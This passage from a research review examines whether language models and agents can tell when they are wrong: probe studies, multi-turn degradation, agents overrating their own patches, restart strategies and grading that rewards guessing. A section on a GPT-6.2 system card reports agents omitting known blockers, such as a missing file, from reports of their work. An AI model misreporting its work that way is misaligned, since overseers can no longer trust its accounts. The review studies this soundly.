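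Gemma improved modestly on its second attempt at trivia, which shows that a model can correct itself without feedback. Kumaran and colleagues looked for the source of this improvement in the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model was asked to check it. A probe on those activations predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.715. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe also weakly predicted which new answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.524.

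The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. They scrambled its internal representation of the answer, which removed almost all of its ability to detect errors, and then restored the original activations at the line break alone. At the best layer, this brought back about 74% of the lost ability. So a model can evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete, and that evaluation can influence a later verdict.

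This is the best evidence here for the defenders' side, but the probe predicts the model's verdict, which was wrong on most of Gemma's errors. The experiments also used short answers and classification tasks, with models of 27 and 7 billion parameters. A model writing a biography continues past "architect" without being asked about it. Kumaran and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal partway through their work. That would help explain R1's recoveries.

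### Early answers in a conversation

In conversations, an early mistake stays in the text while the user adds new information. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and summaries. The models performed 39% worse on average when they received the instructions piece by piece rather than all at once. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, declined about as much as the others.

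Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency between runs. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's better runs with its worse ones. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but some runs went wrong and didn't recover.

In the coding and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Later attempts were also longer, as models added to earlier solutions instead of discarding their assumptions. The link between timing and score is only a correlation, because the problems a model answers early may be the ones where it misjudges what it needs to know.

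A test with a final reminder gives better evidence that the earlier text itself lowers performance. After giving the information piece by piece, the simulated user repeated all of it in one message. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
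| One piece at a time, then all repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message gives the model all the information it needs, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than it does with the plain list. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers.

Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. In Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to information given in pieces as they would if they got it all at once. The models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message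 performance.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, and it includes recent commercial models. The researchers took finished conversations by GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

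Removing earlier replies discards useful work along with mistakes, so a small average effect can hide larger gains and losses. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation got about six attempts, and if every attempt had an independent 15% chance of improving the result, 62% of conversations would improve at least once. Chance isn't the whole explanation, because replacements helped more than plain reruns in the subset of Qwen3-14B conversations where the two were compared.

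Most single replacements changed nothing. Earlier replies can still mislead even recent models, but the damage seems to come from particular replies in particular conversations. If errors generally built on one another, the average gain would probably have been larger. Li and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models' confidence fell at the damaging replies.

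## Whether agents know when a long task is going wrong

An agent gets evidence that a model writing a biography doesn't. It can run the software it edits and read the error message, or see that a web search returned nothing useful. This feedback should make mistakes easier to notice. But a run may take dozens of steps, and the user mostly cares about the final result, so the agent has to judge whether the whole course of action will succeed.

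Research on this is recent, and the results conflict. In one study of coding agents, estimates of success barely beat chance. In another study, agents answered hard questions by searching the web, and their final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy does on short questions.

### Estimates before and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended P(IK), the estimate of whether a model knows an answer, to estimate whether an agent will complete a task in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

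A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the project's history, but it couldn't run or change any code. The researchers asked for estimates in four situations:

- Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
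- After the work, it saw the finished patch, meaning the set of changes to the code, and judged whether the patch was correct.
- In a second kind of review after the work, the prompt told it to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate.

The table gives the average estimate, followed by its AUROC, for the estimates made before and after the work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
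|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every average estimate of success was too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

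The Brier scores, where lower is better, show that the unadjusted estimates were poor forecasts. For the ordinary review, they were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. GPT solves 35% of such tasks, so forecasting 35% every time would score 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. Using each model's own success rate in the same way gives 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. None of the methods in the table did as well as these constant forecasts.

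In all three models, estimates made before the work separated solved from failed tasks slightly better than those made in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. Before one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it couldn't look up the setting's exact name. The reviewer who saw the patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

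The figures are too imprecise to settle whether early estimates are generally better than late ones. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four include 0.5, the score for guessing, so the data don't firmly establish that either model's estimates beat guessing, let alone that the early ones beat the late ones. The agreement among three models adds only a little evidence, because all three would favor the early estimates one time in eight by chance. However, the overconfidence gaps of 34 to 55 points in the ordinary review are far too large to result from a small sample.

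A model might overrate a patch because it recognises its own work. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the full set of tasks, so both judges may have rated its patches higher because they were better. Having the models judge each other's patches did not remove the overconfidence in either case.

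### Falling confidence during the work

If an agent's confidence dropped when a run went off course, an engineer could stop the run early or call in a person. Confidence did drop during the work, but mostly regardless of how the run ended.

| Model | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.51 | 47%, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 0.49 | 80%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.64 |
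| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 0.62 | 37%, 0.52 | 17%, 0.52 |

As before, each cell gives the average estimate and then the AUROC. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet", and they found that the average estimates for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have gone off slightly more readily in the successful runs.

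Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the middle of the run and stayed there. But only 22 of the 100 tasks succeeded, so the interval around 0.64 is roughly 0.50 to 0.78 by a standard approximation.

The lower estimates improved calibration by bringing GPT and Claude closer to their true success rates, but the models got no better at telling successes from failures. The drop should not be taken as a sign of growing insight. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, but a reviewer built on the same model gave the finished patches 61%. Part of the earlier pessimism may have come from looking at unfinished work with few steps left.

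### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

A reviewer who asks whether a patch is correct tends to look for reasons to say yes. Asking what is wrong with it may counter that tendency. One failed patch was supposed to add an identifier to search results from OpenLibrary, a book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer prompted to find bugs read further, found that a later function would still omit the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

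The prompt lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also reduced the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70%, from 72% to 45%. The search averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23.

Better calibration could come from an ability to find faults or from general pessimism that lowers every estimate. To tell which, Kaddour and colleagues measured separately how much the new prompt lowered estimates for solved and failed tasks.

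| Model | Drop for solved tasks | Drop for failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT the prompt lowered everything about equally, which is no help in finding the bad patches. A simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates did better. Platt scaling passes each raw score $s$ through a fixed curve,

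$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to examples whose outcomes are known. This cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01. The researchers don't report whether they tested the curve on tasks that they hadn't used to fit it, so the figure may flatter the method. Like other rescaling, it adds no discrimination, and a good fit to scores as uninformative as GPT's will give nearly every patch a probability close to 35%.

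For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, and the AUROC rose. We would expect this if the models were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding prompt takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but the evidence that it finds bugs rather than just lowering confidence is suggestive for these two models and absent for the third.

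Agreement between models is weak evidence that a forecast is correct when all of them are overconfident. Before starting work, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure, with 50% as the dividing line, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Paying a model to know its limits

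A poor estimate does harm when somebody acts on it, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested decisions as well as estimates. Each model judged its own chances of success.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Before attempting each task, the model was warned that failure could be very costly and estimated its chance of success. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before giving the estimate. All the models, which came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Larger and newer models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family.

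In the next experiment, a model played a contractor who was offered nine programming contracts in a row. For each, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in view, and the prompt included an instruction to learn from contracts the model had accepted and failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that half were within the model's ability. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine positions.

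Let $a_S$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $a_F$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_S-a_F)$$

A perfect judge accepts only the solvable contracts, and all of them, earning $0.50 per contract. A model that accepts everything or declines everything earns nothing on average. Declining at random doesn't help, because it lowers the shares of solvable and unsolvable contracts accepted equally.

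Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, reached the ideal acceptance rate of one half by the fifth contract, and made more money. Its AUROC didn't improve. According to the formula, more caution raises profit only if the model declines unsolvable contracts more often than solvable ones. Sonnet must therefore have been somewhat able to distinguish them from the start, but overconfidence had kept it from using that ability. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed close to zero.

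Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But every model continued to predict success more than half the time, despite having failed half the time. Whether a model accepted a contract depended almost entirely on whether its estimate exceeded a threshold. The thresholds showed some aversion to risk, so a modest loss of confidence could lead to many more refusals. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the optimistic estimates cost them money.

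The game tests a narrower kind of self-knowledge than it seems to, because a model could do well by recognising what language models in general find hard. For most of the models, the solvable contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that all of them had failed, so the contracts included no task that one model alone could solve or would fail.

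### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues then tested agents on longer tasks, using 499 from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call it estimated its chance of success, and after submitting its patch it gave a final estimate. In the prompt, the researchers stressed that accurate estimates mattered more than success. They tested five set-ups with OpenAI models and five with Claude models, and four of the ten had reasoning turned on.

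They expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. For most of the set-ups this didn't happen:

- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks themselves, became much less so.
- The final estimates discriminated significantly better than the first ones in only four of the ten set-ups. All four used OpenAI models.
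- Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Early in a run, the Sonnet models quickly became more confident about tasks they would go on to solve, which raised the AUROC. Their confidence about tasks they would fail also rose, but more slowly, and as it caught up, the AUROC fell below its starting point. Several of these models regained some ability to tell the two kinds of task apart when they reflected on the patch they had submitted.

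Kaddour and colleagues saw almost the reverse during the work, with confidence falling in nearly all of Claude's runs. In both cases, though, much of the change in confidence occurred whether the run was heading for success or failure. If a product stopped agents based on whether their confidence estimates rose or fell, its decisions would depend heavily on which set-up it used.

### Research agents near the end of a search

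Results are much better for agents that search the web for answers, provided that their confidence is measured after they finish. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search Google and visit pages. They worked on 646 questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find; its Chinese counterpart; and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each agent attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

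At the last step, this stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Token probabilities usually did worse. Agreement among the eight attempts came closer to matching stated confidence, and on Humanity's Last Exam one form of semantic entropy beat it in both models the researchers checked.

Halfway through a task, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

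The research agents were overconfident, like the coding agents. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through the task and 65% at the end, but their success rate was 31%. Their final confidence scores still distinguished successes from failures well.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of search direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a school's headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it switched to searching for the Nobel laureate, and to 55% when it combined the two clues, just before that search led to Francis L. Bartels. The agent's confidence then rose from 85% to 95% as it checked him against the remaining clues. In other runs, the agent was highly confident in a lead that it later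 dropped.

A program that detected such switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. It missed about a quarter of the switches that people marked by hand, so the real number is probably higher. Before the last switch in a run, the agent's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answer would be right, but the relationship grew steadily stronger over the five steps after it.

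Hard questions could both cause more switches and make confidence less informative, so the researchers sorted the BrowseComp questions by how many of one model's eight attempts at each had succeeded.

| Questions | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

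The improvement appears in all three groups, so difficulty can't be the only explanation. But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the answer, when the agent has collected more evidence. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of settling on a direction from that of nearing the end. It also has limited practical use, because nobody can tell during a run which switch will be the last.

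The researchers' main prompt asked how likely the current step was to retrieve useful information, not how likely the agent was to answer correctly. An agent could rightly be confident in a search and doubtful about the whole task. As a check, the researchers asked one model directly about its final answer on two benchmarks, once within the run and once through a separate call to the model. Confidence was again weak early and strong at the end, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain the main result.

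The record of an agent's run can give some evidence of trouble earlier than the agent's stated confidence does. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, check the records of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, repeated failed searches predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the failed searches.

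### Restarting a finished run or stopping it midway

If confidence becomes informative only at the end of a run, it might be better to let the run finish and restart it when the final confidence is low. *Last Step Matters* compared this approach with intervening during the run, using one published method for each, on two models and all three benchmarks. The intervention method made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The restart method let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts.

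For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on every benchmark with both models, and accuracy kept rising with further attempts. A short calculation shows why the timing matters. Call the share of flagged runs that really were failing $\pi$, and the chance that a restarted run succeeds $q$. A restart throws away a right answer with probability $1-\pi$, so the average change in right answers per restart is

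$$\Delta=q-(1-\pi)$$

With a threshold of 90% at the end of a run, 88% of flags were correct, and they covered 76% of the failures. Restarting the flagged runs would therefore produce more successes if more than 12% of the new attempts succeeded. Halfway through, the same threshold flagged 96% of the failures, but only 64% of its flags were correct, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%. Restarting those runs would produce more successes only if more than 36% of the new attempts succeeded, which is close to the agents' average success rate of 38%.

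Suppose 38 of 100 runs succeed. The final threshold would restart about 47 of the failures and 6 of the successes. If 38% of the restarted runs then succeeded, total successes would rise from 38 to about 52. Real gains are likely to be smaller because the flagged questions tend to be harder. If 20% of the restarted runs succeeded, the total would be about 43.

This supports Li and colleagues' recommendation of restarts for research agents. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the confidence signal. An agent with ten attempts has more chances to find the answer than an agent with one, and the researchers didn't include a control that restarted runs at random. The two methods also differ in more than timing, because only the restarted agent learns that a particular answer is suspect.

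### Customer service and the history of a run

Final confidence isn't always informative. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to carry out a user's requests over a conversation. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks, so it was no better than guessing. The result comes from a preliminary test of one model.

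The probability of the agent's text had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301. An AUROC of 0.205 is far below the 0.5 expected from chance, although Ma and colleagues describe both results as close to random. Failed runs usually had the higher probability, so reversing the score would give 0.795. A possible reason is that failing agents repeat themselves, which the researchers also observed, and repeated text is easy to predict. The reversal may not be reliable, however, because the same measure scored 0.547 for the same model on the whole benchmark in the paper's main comparison.

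Their own method, called RUPA, looks for trouble in the relations between steps, such as a repeated action or a decision that follows an error:

1. A program turns the record of the run into a graph. Each message, action or tool response becomes a node, and links join steps that repeat, continue or respond to earlier ones.
2. Each node gets a local uncertainty. For the agent's text this is its entropy. For a tool response it comes from signs such as an error or an empty result.
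3. Uncertainty passes along the links to later steps. Some kinds of link carry more than others, and each further step back reduces the amount by a fifth.
4. The risk at step $t$ is the sum of the local uncertainty $U_t$ and the uncertainty $H_t$ inherited from earlier steps.

A link between repeated actions has a strength of 0.95, while a link between consecutive steps has a strength of 0.35. When an action repeats one from three steps earlier, the link between them has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61, before a further adjustment for the reliability of each kind of link. The risk score rises if the earlier attempt was uncertain, even when the agent writes the repeated action fluently and with low entropy.

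Across six models, RUPA's average AUROC on customer service, command-line work and general research tasks ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, and it beat the best rival for every model by 0.01 to 0.05. On customer service it scored 0.68 for Qwen3.5-27B, so the record of the run contained information about failure that was missing from the model's stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the links with random ones for another model, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which suggests that the links contribute some of the signal, but not most of it. The main comparison left out stated confidence, the measure that did best for research agents, so it doesn't show whether an engineer should prefer RUPA or stated confidence.

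The score also helped the agent choose its next action. When Qwen3.5-27B generated several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk, it solved 21.3% of the command-line tasks. It solved 10.5% when it chose at random and 14.1% when it chose by entropy.

### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that the two tasks require different kinds of answer. A BrowseComp question has one short answer that must fit several clues, so an agent that finds the right page can check the answer against each clue, as it did with Bartels. A patch has to pass tests that the agent may never see, including tests of situations it hasn't thought about. If so, the research task is open-ended only until the last step, when it becomes close to a constrained task, and this would explain the sudden rise in AUROC.

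But code isn't always hard to judge. Li and colleagues also ran three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a command-line environment. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end of these runs, as good as for research tasks, and between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, better than for research tasks at that point. They suggest that commands commit an agent to its course because they change files, whereas searches don't. Agents did change direction less often in these tasks than in research.

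A more important difference may be that the agents on Terminal-Bench could run commands and see the results, while the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read. A person who couldn't run a hundred changed lines of code would also struggle to say whether they work. Still, being able to run code isn't enough by itself, since Barkan's agents could do so and most of them didn't improve.

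Differences between models are unlikely to be the main cause. The coding studies with weak results share no models with the research study, so they can't be compared directly. But Qwen3.5-27B was both one of Li's research agents and Ma's customer-service agent. Its final confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 on the research benchmarks and about 0.5 on customer service. The prompts and tasks both differed, but a gap within one model is hard to attribute to differences between models. A customer-service agent gets no page that confirms its answer. It may believe it has done what the customer wanted when it has broken a rule or misunderstood the request.

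The studies also differ in who gives the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent that read the first agent's work, while Barkan and Li had the working agent judge itself. A working agent can see its own earlier reasoning, which could give it evidence or commit it to a mistaken plan. This might explain why Barkan's Sonnet models grew more confident and why a separate agent reading an unfinished run was more skeptical. Li's check weakens this explanation, because asking in a separate call produced the same pattern as asking within the run. Settling the question would require both kinds of estimate on the same coding runs.

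None of these studies covers the newest models, and Kaddour and colleagues used only prompts, so it is unknown whether agents trained to predict failure would do better. The safest reading is that an agent's final judgment of its work is most reliable when the task lets it check the result, and that its confidence partway through is a weak guide to whether it will succeed, with command-line work a partial exception.

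### Noticing an obstacle and reporting it

An agent that states high confidence in a failed run may not have noticed the failure, or may have noticed it and not told the user. Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two, since they measure only what the agent states. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that Gemini's average of 99% reflects a reluctance to express doubt as well as poor judgement.

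OpenAI has tested more directly whether agents report obstacles that blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers this for two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, recounts from the card's overview that both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

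When an agent tries to open a missing file, it receives an error message, which is still in its context when it writes its report. It can mention the problem without any insight into its own activations. The effect of the instructions also suggests that much of the failure is in reporting, because an instruction can't supply a fact the agent lacks. But an instruction might prompt the agent to reread its record and notice something it had missed.

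OpenAI's heading treats the omissions as a matter of honesty. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) likewise lists tests of coding and of a broken search tool under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". An omission could instead come from something like a habit of writing short summaries of what got done. Either way, a report that leaves out the missing file reads to the user like a report of finished work.

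An omission of this kind is at least easy to catch, because the error message remains in the log and a program or a second model can compare the log with the report. The failed patch for qutebrowser had no such error message to look for, and the reviewer who read it wrongly concluded that it made sense.

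## Whether models can be trained to say when they are unsure

An agent that doesn't report a missing file may be doing what its training rewarded, and so may a model that writes a confident biography of someone it has little information about. If rewards cause models to leave out their uncertainty, better rewards should get them to report the signs of error that probes and repeated samples can already detect. Better rewards won't help with long work, though, if it produces no such signs for the model to report.

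### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to the way developers train and grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training data, but it has learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on". Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, a well-calibrated base model will have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The number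 of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many are missing from the data altogether.

A finished product can still avoid these errors. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent a birthday. Later training could also teach a language model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this.

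Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer with some invented content.

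The proof covers a test-taker, not a training run. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They plausibly contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. But the experiments that Kalai's team later published changed prompts and scoring rules, not training, so they don't measure how much of the problem the benchmarks account for. The proof also takes $p$ as given, so it explains why a model with a good estimate of $p$ would ignore it but doesn't show that any model has one.

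### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". The expected score of answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

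They also want the prompt to include the penalty, so that a model can guess in an exam but abstain where mistakes are serious. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a safeguard to four commercial models, in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows results without and with the safeguard, as percentages of all questions, when the prompt mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, since a one-point penalty for each wrong answer lowers a model's score by exactly its share of errors.

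| Model | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using it, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four scored higher. This is good evidence that disagreement between two answers gave the models a usable signal of their errors on short questions, and that they didn't use it by default.

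Telling the models about the penalty also raised their scores. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the scoring rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty increased. But under the rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score with a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The models therefore adjust how often they abstain in response to instructions, but they are still too optimistic about when to answer.

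The scheme needs adjusting for long text. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The whole text then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being right, so under a threshold of 75% the model should refuse to write it. They acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural here. If a grader applied the penalty to each claim instead, the model would do best to keep all 20 claims, and to omit any claim below 75% or mark it as uncertain. But somebody would have to check every claim, and readers might not notice what the model had left out.

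### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which it launched in October 2026, has 3,000 factual questions with short open answers in fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$H=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

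So $H$ is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave.

The lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 are 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At maximum effort, with its default fallback, its net score is 67 and its accuracy is 79%. This implies that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of questions, out of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. At the next two effort settings down, its net scores of 65 and 64 and accuracies of 78% and 77% imply rates of about 59% and 57%.

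Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, while the two Gemini models almost never do. Such a wide gap between strong models suggests that developers have a good deal of control over guessing, at least on short questions. The gap is weaker evidence of which models can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

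A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee more reliable answers. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, so 87% of its attempted answers are right. A hypothetical model that got 30 right and 3 wrong and declined the other 67 would have a hallucination rate of 4%, more than 50 points lower than Fable 5.2's, but 91% of its attempted answers would be right, an improvement of only four points.

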